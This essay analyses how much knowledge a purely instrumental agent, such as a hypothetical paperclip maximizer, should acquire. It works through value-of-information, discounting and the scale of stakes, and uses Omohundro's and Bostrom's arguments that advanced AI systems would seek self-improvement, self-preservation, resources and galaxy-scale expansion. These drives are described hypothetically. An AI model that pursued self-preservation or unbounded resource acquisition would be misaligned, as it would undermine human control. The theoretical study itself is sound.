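# How much knowledge acquisition long horizons and large stakes demand of any goal

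## What is knowledge worth to an agent that wants something else?

An agent may want knowledge for its own sake, or only for what it helps the agent do. Philosophers call what an agent wants for its own sake its final goal, and say that anything that helps achieve that goal has instrumental value for the agent. Most people value knowledge in both ways. For an agent that values knowledge only as a means, the amount worth acquiring depends on the agent's goal, how much the agent controls, and how long it has to use what it learns.

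The usual example is a machine that wants only paperclips. The philosopher Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it to illustrate that an artificial mind need not have human motives. Such a machine would need some physics, because it has to find ore and energy and bend wire, and better physics would let it do these things with less waste. The AI theorist Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, writes that it would "do whatever science is necessary" to build the best technology for turning galaxies into paperclips. The necessary science could range from the contents of a steelmaker's handbook to a complete theory of matter, and the work could take anywhere from an afternoon to a million years.

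*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the thesis that agents with widely different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. Knowledge is an obvious candidate. Decision theorists measure how strong the reason to seek it is by the value of information, which is the expected result of the agent's best choice with the information minus the expected result of its best choice without it. (An expected result is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.) In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard used this measure to work out the most a construction company should pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid for a contract. The answer is the company's expected profit if it can set its own bid knowing that figure, minus its expected profit if it has to guess.

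### A worked example

Suppose the paperclip machine has two ways of making clips. Method A yields 100 clips from each unit of resource. Method B is untried. It has a 0.3 probability of yielding 120 clips per unit and a 0.7 probability of yielding 70, for an average of 85. If the machine has to choose now, it uses A and gets 100.

Now suppose a test would show for certain how good B is. With probability 0.3 the result is good, and the machine switches to B and gets 120. Otherwise it stays with A and gets 100. Before running the test, it can therefore expect 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 100 = 106, so the test is worth 6 clips for each unit of resource the machine processes afterwards. Because the test removes all the uncertainty that bears on the choice, it provides what decision theorists call perfect information, and no other test of B can be worth more.

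A less reliable test can be worth much less. The machine should switch to B only if it is more than 60% confident that B is the good kind, because at 60% the two methods have the same expected yield. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever kind B is. A favourable result raises the machine's confidence from 30% to about 63%, which is just enough for a switch, and the test is worth 0.6 clips per unit, a tenth of the value of the perfect test. If the test is right only 75% of the time, a favourable result raises confidence to only about 56%. The machine still learns something about B, but the test is worth nothing because the machine will keep using A whatever the result.

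So information has instrumental value only through the decisions it might change. Had B's best possible yield been 95, even the perfect test would have been worthless, since no result could have made the machine switch from A. Likewise, a finding about distant galaxies matters to the machine if and only if some possible version of the finding would change how it makes clips.

An agent that calculates the value of everything can still look for the surprises a curious agent would stumble upon, even though nobody can tell in advance which findings will matter. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book on superintelligent AI, reasonably argues that an agent without any curiosity can notice that odd patches of ground have sometimes hidden something useful, form a general idea of information that proves valuable for unforeseen reasons, and set aside some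 effort for investigating oddities when this is easy to do. Undirected research can therefore have a positive value of information, but the agent still has to estimate that value, and its estimate will be much rougher than the one for method B.

### Why free information does not hurt an ideal agent on its own

No test in the example had a negative value. This holds generally under certain assumptions, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in a short paper in 1967. The table gives the argument for methods A and B. Each cell in the first two columns holds the probability of a test result multiplied by what the method yields given that result.

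| | Test shows B is good (0.3) | Test shows B is poor (0.7) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Method B | 36 | 49 | 85 |
| Best method in each column | 36 | 70 | 106 |

A machine that chooses without the test has to pick one row and keep to it, so the best it can expect is the larger of the two row sums, 100. A machine that chooses after the test can pick the better cell in each column. The best cell in a column is at least as large as any other cell in it, so the sum of the best cells cannot be smaller than the sum of any single row. Write g(a, e) for the probability of result e multiplied by the expected yield of act a given e. The proof then comes down to one inequality, which holds for any number of acts and results:

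Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e)

The two sides are equal only when a single act is best whatever the result, so that the information changes no decision. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare the two sides to two ways of setting taxes. A government that gives each state the tax regime that suits it best will do at least as well, in total, as one that imposes a single regime on the whole country.

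Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good's answer is purely instrumental: whoever uses the fuller evidence can expect to choose better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

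The theorem applies only to free information, and Ahmed and Salow stress that information is free only if getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunities. Almost no research is free in that sense. The theorem also holds only in expectation. With the test that is right 80% of the time, there is a 14% chance that B is poor but the test favours it, in which case the machine switches and gets 70 when it could have had 100.

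The proof also depends on several other assumptions. Bostrom names two that often fail in practice. The first is that knowledge has no final value for the agent, good or bad, since an agent that wanted to remain ignorant of something would lose by learning it. The second is that nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. The result is therefore safest for an agent on its own, because information can harm an agent that has rivals. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the test must not alter the thing it tests, as happens in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello lights a match to check that he has kept it dry. The agent must also expect to revise its beliefs correctly and then act on them, since a test is no use to an agent that will respond to the result by choosing the worst option.

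Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it. An agent may then turn down a free look because accepting would itself be bad news. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose hand can stand at any of 60 positions, and a viewer who can place it only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, two of which are even. Every glance therefore favours the wrong answer about whether the position is odd or even, and someone about to bet on that question would do better not to look. Philosophers dispute whether perception really works like this. These cases show that the theorem is not a truism, but they depend on rather special set-ups. They give a paperclip machine no reason to avoid studying metallurgy, and the limit on most research comes instead from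 the time and resources it takes.

### Stakes, horizon and discounting

Whether a test is worth the resources it uses depends on how much the agent will use the result. Once the machine knows that B is good, it can use B for every unit of resource without running the test again. Economists call this kind of knowledge non-rival, because using it doesn't use it up. The test is therefore worth 6 clips times the number of units to which the machine will apply the result.

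That number is the stakes multiplied by the horizon. The stakes are the quantity of resources or outcomes that the agent's decisions govern in each period. The horizon is how far into the future the agent cares about outcomes and can affect them. A machine that processes 1,000 units a year for 100 years will process 100,000 units, and would trade as many as 600,000 clips for the perfect test.

This assumes that the machine cares as much about a clip in the last year as about one today. Many agents care less about later outcomes. Economists represent this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an outcome's value for each period of delay. With a yearly factor of 0.99, 100 clips next year count for as much as 99 now, and 100 clips in fifty years count for about 60. Even an endless future then has a finite weight, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. This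 total is the effective horizon, the number of undiscounted periods that would weigh as much as the whole discounted future. It is 10 years at a discount factor of 0.9 and 1,000 years at 0.999.

An agent with an endless future and a discount factor of 0.99 thus has ten times as much reason to test method B as one with a factor of 0.9. Patience matters much less if the actual horizon is short. With only ten years left, the agents' futures are worth about 9.6 and 6.5 undiscounted years to them, so the more patient one has only about 1.5 times as much reason to run the test.

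Health economists make the same calculation with real numbers. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2000), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, applied it to donepezil, then a new drug for Alzheimer's disease, whose main trial had followed patients for only 24 weeks. They used a model of the disease to extend the forecast to 210 weeks, and valued a year of life in full health at $50,000. On the existing evidence the drug was probably worth its cost, but there was a 32% chance that it was not. Removing all the uncertainty would have been worth about $389 per patient, or $339 million across the estimated 872,087 current and future American patients over the drug's useful life, with later patients discounted. A study that costs more than this total cannot be worthwhile, and one that costs less is worthwhile only if it removes enough of the uncertainty.

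The same calculation also ranks the questions by value. Knowing how long the drug's effect lasts would have been worth up to $270 million, and knowing the exact direct costs of care at most $38 million. An agent that wants knowledge only as a means has reason to be just as selective, even when the stakes are large.

### The amount of research and the share

An agent that can both learn and act has to divide its resources between exploration (acting to learn) and exploitation (acting on the best option known so far). In the textbook case, a player faces a row of levers with unknown payouts and has too little time to try them all. The player does best by sampling some levers and then pulling the most promising one until time runs out.

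We can describe the outcome of that division by how much research the agent does in total or by its research share, the fraction of its resources that goes into research. The two are easily confused. Suppose that testing method B uses up resources that could have made clips, and leave discounting aside. If the machine has N units and the test takes K of them, the test is worth running when 106 × (N − K) is greater than 100 × N, or when K is less than about 5.7% of N. A machine with 1,000 units should give up at most 56 of them, while a machine with a billion units should be willing to give up more than 56 million. The most the machine should use on the test grows in proportion to its stakes, but the largest share it should use stays at about 5.7%.

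It may actually use far less. If the test needs only 50 units, both machines use 50, which is 5% of the smaller one's resources and a twenty-millionth of the larger one's. Larger stakes then reduce the share of resources that goes to research without changing the amount. The amount grows only if there are further tests that required too many resources for the small machine but are worth running for the large one.

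The essay at If Anyone Builds It describes an extreme case of this contrast, a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake but cannot work out the recipe in advance. It might use up one galaxy over a million years, trying every plausible kind of cheesecake and every technology with the slightest chance of helping, until the gains from further trials became negligible. Then it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and never experiment again. Its research would be immense by human standards but would use only a billionth of its resources.

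On the view drawn from Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, a far-sighted agent with almost any final goal would do a massive amount of research, because what it learned would improve everything it did afterwards. On the opposing view, the value of further knowledge soon falls off, so an agent with a settled goal learns what it needs and spends the rest of its resources on the goal. The cheesecake eater fits both descriptions if its research is massive in absolute terms but takes up only a small share of its resources. The remaining disagreement is about how much there is to learn that would still change a decision. Beyond method B there may be a method C and a method D, each with some chance of beating the last, and how far that series runs depends on the physical world and on the goal, regardless of the size of the stakes.

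## What do Omohundro and Bostrom say a far-sighted agent would learn?

A discovery that made the paperclip machine better at thinking or learning would improve every decision it made afterwards, while Method B would improve only one. A machine with a long future might therefore do best to study itself first.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, starts from this point and argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and gather resources. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that a system will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess.

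### Why a lasting agent would study itself

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk about the paper, lays out the steps most clearly. A system with a goal takes the actions most likely to achieve it. Once it is capable enough, it can also change its own software and hardware. If it makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns to learn faster, it will have "better performance forever". Few other actions have effects that last so long, so the system has a strong reason to look for such changes.

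If a system changed itself in a way that subtly altered its goal, it might behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. It therefore has reason to understand itself in detail before it changes anything. It also has reason to work out exactly what its goal is, since its designers may have left the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm. Omohundro concludes that virtually every system will have a strong drive to model itself.

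This argument from the horizon doesn't depend on what the system wants, but it depends heavily on the word "forever". Suppose the paperclip machine has to stop production while it studies itself, and the study will raise its yield by 1%. With ten years left, it should stop for at most 36 days. With a million years left, it should be willing to stop for 9,900 years. Both limits are about 1% of the time remaining, a fixed share like the 5.7% for the test of method B. A machine about to make its last batch has no reason to study itself, and one that discounts the future steeply has almost none.

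The argument also gives a system more reason to study some subjects than others. A system that wants to redesign itself needs to know its own programs and hardware, and which problems it is likely to face. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, suggests that it would learn from experience how often each kind of problem comes up and how well each algorithm performs. Any reason to study less closely related subjects has to come from what the system does with matter and energy.

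### Resources, efficiency and the limits on learning

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. All but self-preservation relate fairly directly to knowledge.

The chess robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) infers that such a system would search for new resources, develop better ways of using known ones, such as solar and fusion energy, and gather information by trading, spying and building better sensors. Most resources are in space, so the search eventually leads there. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) says that the designers of a chess machine may find that it wants to build a spaceship, "especially if their time horizon is very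 long". The time horizon matters because a robot that will play for only one more week has no use for the metals in an asteroid.

The efficiency drive works like self-improvement. Omohundro points out that a system has to spend resources on discovering a more efficient method only once, and benefits from it for the rest of its lifetime. It benefits most if it finds the method early, since a method found halfway through its life can improve only the second half. An agent of this kind would therefore do much of its research early and might do little later, so the share of its resources it spends on research in its first years could be a poor guide to the share over its whole life.

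Creativity is the drive closest to open-ended research, but it is also the one Omohundro argues for least. He expects it to lead to new concepts, theorems, devices and processes. In the Singularity Summit talk he gives it only a few sentences, saying that it will push systems towards innovation, particularly if their goals are open-ended. In the 2013 restatement, the fourth heading is self-improvement, and creativity no longer has its own heading.

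Omohundro's resource balance principle also limits research. It holds that an agent has divided a resource well when a little more of it would do equal good in every use. If a body would gain more from larger lungs than from a larger heart, it would work better if the lungs took some of the heart's space. Omohundro applies the principle to the time a system spends on each learning task and the effort it spends proving each theorem. He also observes that a program usually gains less from each addition to its space, and that this pattern is very common. An agent that follows the principle will stop learning about a subject when its resources would do more good elsewhere.

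According to Omohundro, a rational system keeps memories only to make better decisions later. It would store in full detail what it learned from meeting a tiger and compress less important memories, and it might discard the record of an experience that will never recur.

The same reasoning applies to thought. A system could think about what to do, then think about how to think about it, and so on, but at some point acting has a higher expected value than thinking further. Omohundro describes a program devised by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter in 2002 that balances the two. For any well-defined problem, if the instance is large enough, the program takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible algorithm. It runs the best method found so far while searching for a proof that some other method is better, and it spends nearly all of its running time on the best method. A search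 for improvements can thus be very general and still use a small share of an agent's resources.

### How technology and resources reinforce each other

Bostrom shares the idea but finds the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom gives five examples of instrumental convergence, which he repeated in a 2014 book. Two are survival and keeping one's final goals unchanged, and the other three bear on learning.

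*Cognitive enhancement* means becoming more rational and intelligent, which tends to improve an agent's decisions. Bostrom adds that, for similar reasons, agents will tend to value many kinds of information. *Technological perfection* means finding more efficient ways to turn given inputs into whatever the agent values. *Resource acquisition* means getting more of those inputs, such as matter, energy, space and time.

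Bostrom treats cognitive enhancement, technology and resources under separate headings, but each adds to the value of the others. A resource's value depends on what the agent can do with it, and an agent with mature technology could use raw matter and energy for almost any purpose. Technology also makes resources easier to obtain. An agent that can build a von Neumann probe, a spaceship that repairs and copies itself, could gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe after one successful launch, assuming that nobody else lives there. The agent can then use some of the new resources for computing, which helps it find better technology and better uses for everything it has.

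Bostrom follows this process furthest in the case of a superintelligence that cares only about a small region, such as its home planet. Such an agent might seem to have no use for other galaxies. He argues that it would still have reason to harvest them, because it could build computers to calculate better ways of using the resources at home, and stronger defences to protect them. Since each further acquisition would keep getting cheaper, he thinks the process "might well continue indefinitely" even with steeply declining returns. (He adds in a note that discounting would not by itself end the expansion, because it shrinks the present cost of a future probe along with the benefit.)

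This passage gives the best support in either writer's work for research on an enormous scale. It also implies that an agent that cares only about its home planet could devote a far larger share of its resources to research than the paperclip machine, even though its goal is far narrower. When the paperclip machine uses a galaxy for computing, it gives up all the clips it could have made from that galaxy, whereas the other agent gives up only the chance to build more defences.

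The argument still depends on some chance that further calculation will find a better plan. An agent that knows it has found the best plan has no reason to add another computer, however few resources that would take. Bostrom's claim that expansion would continue is also easier to defend than a claim that research would, because the agent could put the extra resources into defences once it had little left to calculate.

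### When knowledge and technology are not worth having

Bostrom qualifies all of this heavily. He sees no general reason for an agent to seek forms of cognitive enhancement that do nothing for its goal. Which abilities are useful depends on the agent's goal and situation, and an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge or intelligence of its own.

Bostrom uses the sea squirt to illustrate the drawbacks of intelligence. The larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. It may still have much of its life ahead of it, but it has few decisions left to make, so it has little use for complex information processing. A long future makes knowledge valuable only if the agent will keep facing choices that the knowledge could improve.

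Bostrom and Omohundro disagree about how much of its own reasoning an agent would correct. An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Omohundro infers that a self-improving system would want to remove every irrationality it has, including those that nobody yet exploits, if doing so doesn't take too many resources. Bostrom replies, in effect, that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by leaving some incoherent beliefs alone, and saves the effort of fixing them.

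Bostrom seems right about betting, especially for an agent with no rivals. But some irrationalities harm an agent even without an opponent. In one of Omohundro's examples, an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, so it wastes time and energy driving in circles. An agent has good reason to find and correct a fault like this, but much less reason to perfect its beliefs about bets it will never take.

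An agent also has to spend resources obtaining a technology, learning to use it and integrating it with what it already has. Whether a technology counts as an improvement also depends on whose goals are considered. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who opposed them may have had good instrumental reasons, because the looms threatened to make their skills obsolete.

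These costs apply even to a singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rivals or opposition. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect the technologies that helped it shape the world as it wished, probably including space colonisation and some very capable form of manufacturing. But in his sixteenth note he lists five reasons why it might leave a technology undeveloped:

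1. It foresees that it will have no use for the technology.
2. Development would cost too much relative to the expected benefit, perhaps because the technology will never suit any of its ends, or because it discounts the future very steeply.
3. One of its final values forbids that line of development.
4. It is not certain of remaining stable, and the technology could threaten its stability or make a collapse worse. A world government might avoid developing tools that would help rebels, or easy ways to make weapons of mass destruction.
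5. It has made a binding commitment not to develop the technology, which still holds even though development would now be convenient.

He adds that a singleton would also lack some present-day motives for developing technology, such as those that come from unwanted arms races.

The first two reasons could apply to a singleton with almost any goal, and together they could rule out a great deal of science. But a singleton often can't tell that a technology will be useless, or require too many resources, until it has done some of the research. So it would have reason to do a good deal of small-scale preliminary research on technologies it never built.

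Bostrom makes his strongest claim about cognitive enhancement only for an agent that has "fairly unbounded" final goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so perhaps to shape the future of life and the accessible cosmos. Such an agent would place a "very high instrumental value" on enhancing its own mind. He says this holds "at least in this special case", which leaves open whether it holds more widely.

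### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that most final goals give an agent some reason to learn is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that most final goals call for research on a vast scale.

Both writers clearly support the weak claim. Bostrom says that agents will tend to value many kinds of information as a means, and Omohundro says that virtually every system will have a drive to model itself. The claim is also hard to dispute, because an agent that does not fully understand its world will nearly always face some choice it could make better with more information. But a machine that studied metallurgy for an afternoon and then learned nothing more would satisfy it.

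Neither writer states the strong claim explicitly, but several of their remarks point towards it. Omohundro expects systems to use every atom, joule and moment to further their goals, and to become more rational as they gain resources. Bostrom writes of a singleton that perfects its technology, and of surplus galaxies turned into computers. We need three further premises to get from the weak claim to the strong one.

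One premise is a long horizon, meaning that the agent cares about outcomes far in the future, can affect them, and will keep facing choices that knowledge could improve. Omohundro assumes this when he says that better performance will last forever. Bostrom implicitly accepts that this premise can be false, since he lists a very high discount rate among the reasons for leaving a technology undeveloped.

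Another concerns the stakes. The agent must be able to gain control of a great deal, and its goal must be one that it can achieve better with more. This is why Bostrom specifies fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. Omohundro assumes something weaker, that more resources usually allow better outcomes. That is enough to give an agent a reason to want more, but the reason may be too slight to pay for a research programme. (Bostrom suggests in another note that even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources in order to check its work.)

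The best amount of research depends on the last premise, that research keeps producing useful results. Suppose again that the machine has to stop making clips while it does research. Another year of research that raises the yield by a fraction *g* is worthwhile only if the machine has more than about 1/*g* years left, so a 1% gain requires about a century. The table gives the best amount of research for two horizons under three assumptions about returns, without discounting.

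| How much each year of research raises the yield | Research in a life of 10,000 years | Research in a life of 10 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in the first year, then nothing | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1% in the first year, then half as much each year as the year before | 7 years | 17 years |
| 1% every year | All but about the last 100 years | All but about the last 100 years |

If the gains from research never shrink, the machine should do almost nothing else until near the end of its life. If they halve each year, a life a thousand times longer justifies only ten more years of research. The total of 17 years might still be a vast amount of work by human standards if the machine controls a galaxy, but it is less than two millionths of the machine's life.

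Neither extreme is a very plausible description of real research. Gains of 1% a year for 9,900 years would multiply the yield by more than 10⁴², and no factory could get that many more clips from the same metal. Gains that halve every year seem too pessimistic for an agent that has barely begun to study physics. Omohundro says that returns commonly diminish, and Bostrom says that expansion could continue even if they diminished steeply, which leaves room for a wide range of cases in between. They give good reasons to think that a patient and powerful agent would value its first discoveries very highly, but they don't estimate how quickly the value of later discoveries would fall.

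## How do a longer horizon and larger stakes raise the value of knowledge?

However early or late a discovery comes in a programme of research, an agent that wants it only as a means can work out its worth by multiplying three numbers:

worth of a discovery = gain per unit × units per period × effective horizon

If a finding gains *g* clips per unit and the machine processes *n* units a year, it brings in *gn* extra clips every year. Discounting turns that stream into a single sum. An agent with a yearly discount rate *r* treats 1 + *r* clips next year as equal to one clip now, so its discount factor is 1/(1 + *r*). If the gains start a year from now and never end, they add up to

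gn/(1 + r) + gn/(1 + r)² + gn/(1 + r)³ + … = gn/r

The effective horizon is therefore 1/*r* years, which is 20 years at a rate of 5% and 100 years at 1%. (The formula 1/(1 − discount factor) gives one year more, because it also counts the present year.)

### When the test of method B is worth its price

The perfect test of method B was worth 6 clips per unit. Suppose the test uses up resources that would have made 3,000 clips, and the machine processes 10 units a year. The expected gain is 60 clips a year. This is worth 1,200 clips at a discount rate of 5% and 6,000 at 1%, so the machine should run the test only at the lower rate. The break-even rate is 2%, since 60/0.02 = 3,000.

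If the 5% machine instead processes 100 units a year, the same test gains 600 clips a year, which is worth 12,000, so the machine should clearly run it. Larger stakes can thus make up for less patience, because the test is worth running whenever the product of the two exceeds what the test uses up.

A longer life raises the value of knowledge much less for a machine that discounts future clips. Without discounting, a machine that processes 10 units a year takes 50 years to recover the 3,000 clips it used on the test. At a 1% discount rate, it takes about 70 years, and each century after that adds less than the one before. Extending this machine's life from a thousand years to a million adds less than a third of a clip to the test's present value. Larger stakes have no such limit, since doubling the number of units always doubles the finding's value.

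The stakes may also grow with time. Bostrom estimates that, on scales where galaxies are spread fairly evenly, colonising probes would reach new resources at a rate proportional to the square of the time since launch. If the machine turned this matter into clips as it arrived, the value of a discovery made at the start would be proportional to 1/*r*³ instead of 1/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate. Because production would keep growing, halving the discount rate would multiply the discovery's value by eight instead of two.

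### Findings that go out of date or come late

A finding may stop being useful long before the agent stops making decisions. If the test result has a chance *h* of becoming useless each year, the machine has to discount future years for that chance as well as for its impatience, so the result is worth about 60/(*r* + *h*). If the result takes *L* years to arrive, its value is also multiplied by e^(−*rL*). The table applies both corrections to the test, which still costs 3,000 clips.

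| Yearly discount rate | 10 units a year | 100 units a year | 10 units, 3% yearly chance of going out of date | 10 units, results after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,200 | 12,000 | 750 | 441 |
| 2% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 1,200 | 2,011 |
| 1% | 6,000 | 60,000 | 1,500 | 4,912 |
| 0.1% | 60,000 | 600,000 | 1,935 | 58,812 |

In the fourth column, knowledge goes out of date quickly, so patience adds little to its value. Even a machine that didn't discount at all would value the result at only 60/0.03 = 2,000 clips, and would be right to refuse the test. The test would be worthwhile only if the machine had more units to process.

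The yield of method B is a physical fact, so it is not obvious what could make the result go out of date for a machine without rivals. The ore might change, or the machine might discover a method C that beats both A and B. The second possibility is a weak objection to research as a whole, because C replaces B only if it makes more clips. When an agent's own progress makes its findings obsolete, each finding is useful for less time, but the research programme can still be worth more than before.

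Delay, however, reduces the value of knowledge more for an impatient agent, even one with larger stakes. A machine with a 5% discount rate and 50 units a year and a machine with a 1% rate and 10 units a year both value an immediate result at 6,000 clips. But the first should wait at most about 14 years for it, while the second could wait 69. If the study took 200 years, the 1% machine would need about 37 units a year to justify it, and the 5% machine about 550,000. The stakes needed rise exponentially with the delay, so larger stakes are a poor substitute for patience in slow, basic research.

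### How long medical evidence stays useful

Health economists have to put numbers on the horizon and the stakes whenever they value a proposed trial. The $339 million that Claxton and colleagues calculated for donepezil depended on how many patients would take the drug over its useful life, which nobody could know in advance. Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008) complain in *The Half-Life of Truth* that analysts seem to choose such horizons arbitrarily. A ten-year horizon, for example, is a proxy for the arrival of new treatments, new prices and new evidence from elsewhere.

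In a simplified model of these changes, Philips and colleagues found that the value of settling the whole decision could rise or fall over time. It might rise, for example, if a drug that was clearly too expensive fell in price enough to make the choice uncertain. But the value of the facts that current research could establish tended to decline. Their result suggests that *h* depends more on the piece of evidence than on the problem it bears on. Doctors may still be choosing among Alzheimer's treatments for centuries, but a trial that runs today can only compare today's drugs.

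For drugs, at least, Hoyle's *Historical Lifetimes of Drugs in England* provides an estimate of *h*. It covers 455 drugs launched between 1981 and 2007, excluding those with very low sales. The estimated mean lifetime was 57 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 39 to 79, and the median was 46. Drugs that sold little tended to disappear sooner. Because none had been on sale for anything like 57 years, the mean comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data, and it could easily be wrong.

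Hoyle then calculated that, under certain assumptions, information about a drug is worth 21 times as much to all present and future patients as to one year's patients. A mean lifetime of 57 years corresponds to a yearly chance of replacement of about 1.75%. With a discount rate of 3.5%, which British health economists commonly use, the simple formula gives a similar multiplier of 1/(0.035 + 0.0175), or about 19. With the same chance of replacement, abolishing discounting would only triple the value of the research, while a tenfold increase in the number of patients would multiply it by ten.

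### Why large operations buy better information

Economists noticed the effect of stakes long before anyone applied it to artificial agents. Arrow (1973), in *Information and Economic Behavior*, pointed out that the cost of learning about a production method does not depend on how much one then produces, so a large producer should buy better information than a small one. Heal (1998), in *The Economics of Increasing Returns*, gives the example of a portfolio manager, who pays the same to research a security whether she then buys 1,000 units or 100,000.

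Wilson (1975), in *Informational Economies of Scale*, showed that a larger operation justifies better information, which also justifies a larger operation. Together, these effects can mean that no finite size is best, even if production itself has no economies of scale, so that doubling the inputs exactly doubles the output.

The paperclip machine can illustrate the loop. Suppose it can obtain as many units of resource as it likes, but each uses up the equivalent of 100 clips. With method A it breaks even on each unit, so it has no reason to grow. If it spends 3,000 clips on a test, it has a 0.3 chance of learning that method B yields 120 clips per unit, a net gain of 20. The expected gain is therefore 6 clips per unit, so the test is worth running if the machine plans to process more than 500 units after a good result. Since the gain per unit never shrinks, it should then process as many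 as it can get. At the larger size it can also test a method C that would have required too many clips before, and if that succeeds, the gain on each further unit would be larger still.

Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp (2005), in *Information Acquisition and Portfolio Under-Diversification*, found the same loop in a model of investors. Learning about an asset makes it less risky for an investor to hold, so she expects to hold more of it, which makes learning still more about it worthwhile. She ends up with an ordinary diversified fund plus a concentrated holding in whatever she has studied. The loop has a limit, because putting everything into one asset would be too risky. If learning gets harder as it goes on, investors in the model still specialise, but less sharply, and those with enough capacity to learn begin to study a second source of risk.

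Wilson's unbounded scale should be read in the same way. In his examples, nothing inside the operation limits its growth, but something outside usually does, such as ore getting harder to reach, buyers running out, or another firm owning the next mine. A singleton in an empty universe would meet fewer of these limits than any firm does. For such an agent, Wilson's argument gives some support to Bostrom's picture, in which better technology brings in more resources and more resources improve technology. But the argument only supports the agent doing more research in total, not spending a larger share of its resources on research.

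Information can also have a minimum useful size, which keeps small operations from acquiring any. The test of B that was right only 75% of the time was worth nothing. Chade and Schlee's *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2001) sets out general conditions under which the first small amount of information is worth nothing at the margin. Under these conditions, an agent acquires no information until its stakes pass some threshold, and then acquires a lot at once. The paper also gives examples where the conditions fail, so the threshold is common but not universal.

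### The square root of the population

So far the machine has faced a test of fixed size, but an agent can often choose how much evidence to collect, and the best amount changes with the stakes. In *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) proved that the best size for a trial grows in proportion to the square root of the number of patients whose treatment depends on its result. Their proof extends a result that Cheng and colleagues published in 2003.

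Let *N* be the total number of patients and *n* the number in the trial. A patient in the trial may get the worse treatment. Let *c* be the average loss per trial patient, compared with giving everyone the better treatment. The total loss from the trial is then *cn*.

After the trial, doctors give the remaining patients the treatment that looks better, and sometimes they choose wrongly. The error in their estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. They are likely to choose wrongly only if the true difference between the treatments is about that small, and the probability of so small a difference is also proportional to 1/√*n*. Even then, each patient loses only an amount of that same order. Multiplying the probability by the loss gives an average of *b*/*n* per future patient, where *b* depends on how variable the outcomes are and how likely the treatments were to be nearly equal. Almost all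 of the *N* patients come after the trial, so the total expected loss is about

cn + bN/n

Adding a patient to the trial costs *c* and saves about *bN*/*n*². The best trial is the one where these are equal, which gives

n = √(bN/c)

In the simplest example, the old treatment is known to work half the time, and the new one is equally likely to have any success rate from 0 to 100%. Everyone in the trial gets the new treatment. If doctors knew its success rate, they could expect to cure 62.5% of patients, compared with 50% of those in the trial, so *c* is 0.125. Here *b* is also 0.125, and the best trial has √*N* patients.

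| Patients in all | Patients in the best trial | Share in the trial | Expected cures lost for lack of full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 25 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 250 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0.01% | 2,500 |

The formula is an approximation for large populations, but it works well even for small ones. For 100 patients, an exact calculation gives a trial of 9.

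A population a million times larger thus justifies a trial a thousand times larger, and the share of patients in the trial falls to a thousandth of what it was. The larger population loses only one cure in 40,000, instead of one in 40. It gets nearly all the benefit that research on this question could bring, so the small share of patients in the trial doesn't mean that research is neglected.

Stallard and colleagues also consider a population with no fixed limit, in which each patient's outcome counts for λ times as much as the one before. The same formula holds, with *N* replaced by *N\** = 1/(1 − λ). They point out that 1 − λ can also represent a constant chance, after each patient, that a better treatment arrives and ends the trial's usefulness. *N\** is then the expected number of patients before that happens. Impatience and obsolescence are mathematically the same here, which is why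 *r* and *h* could be added together earlier.

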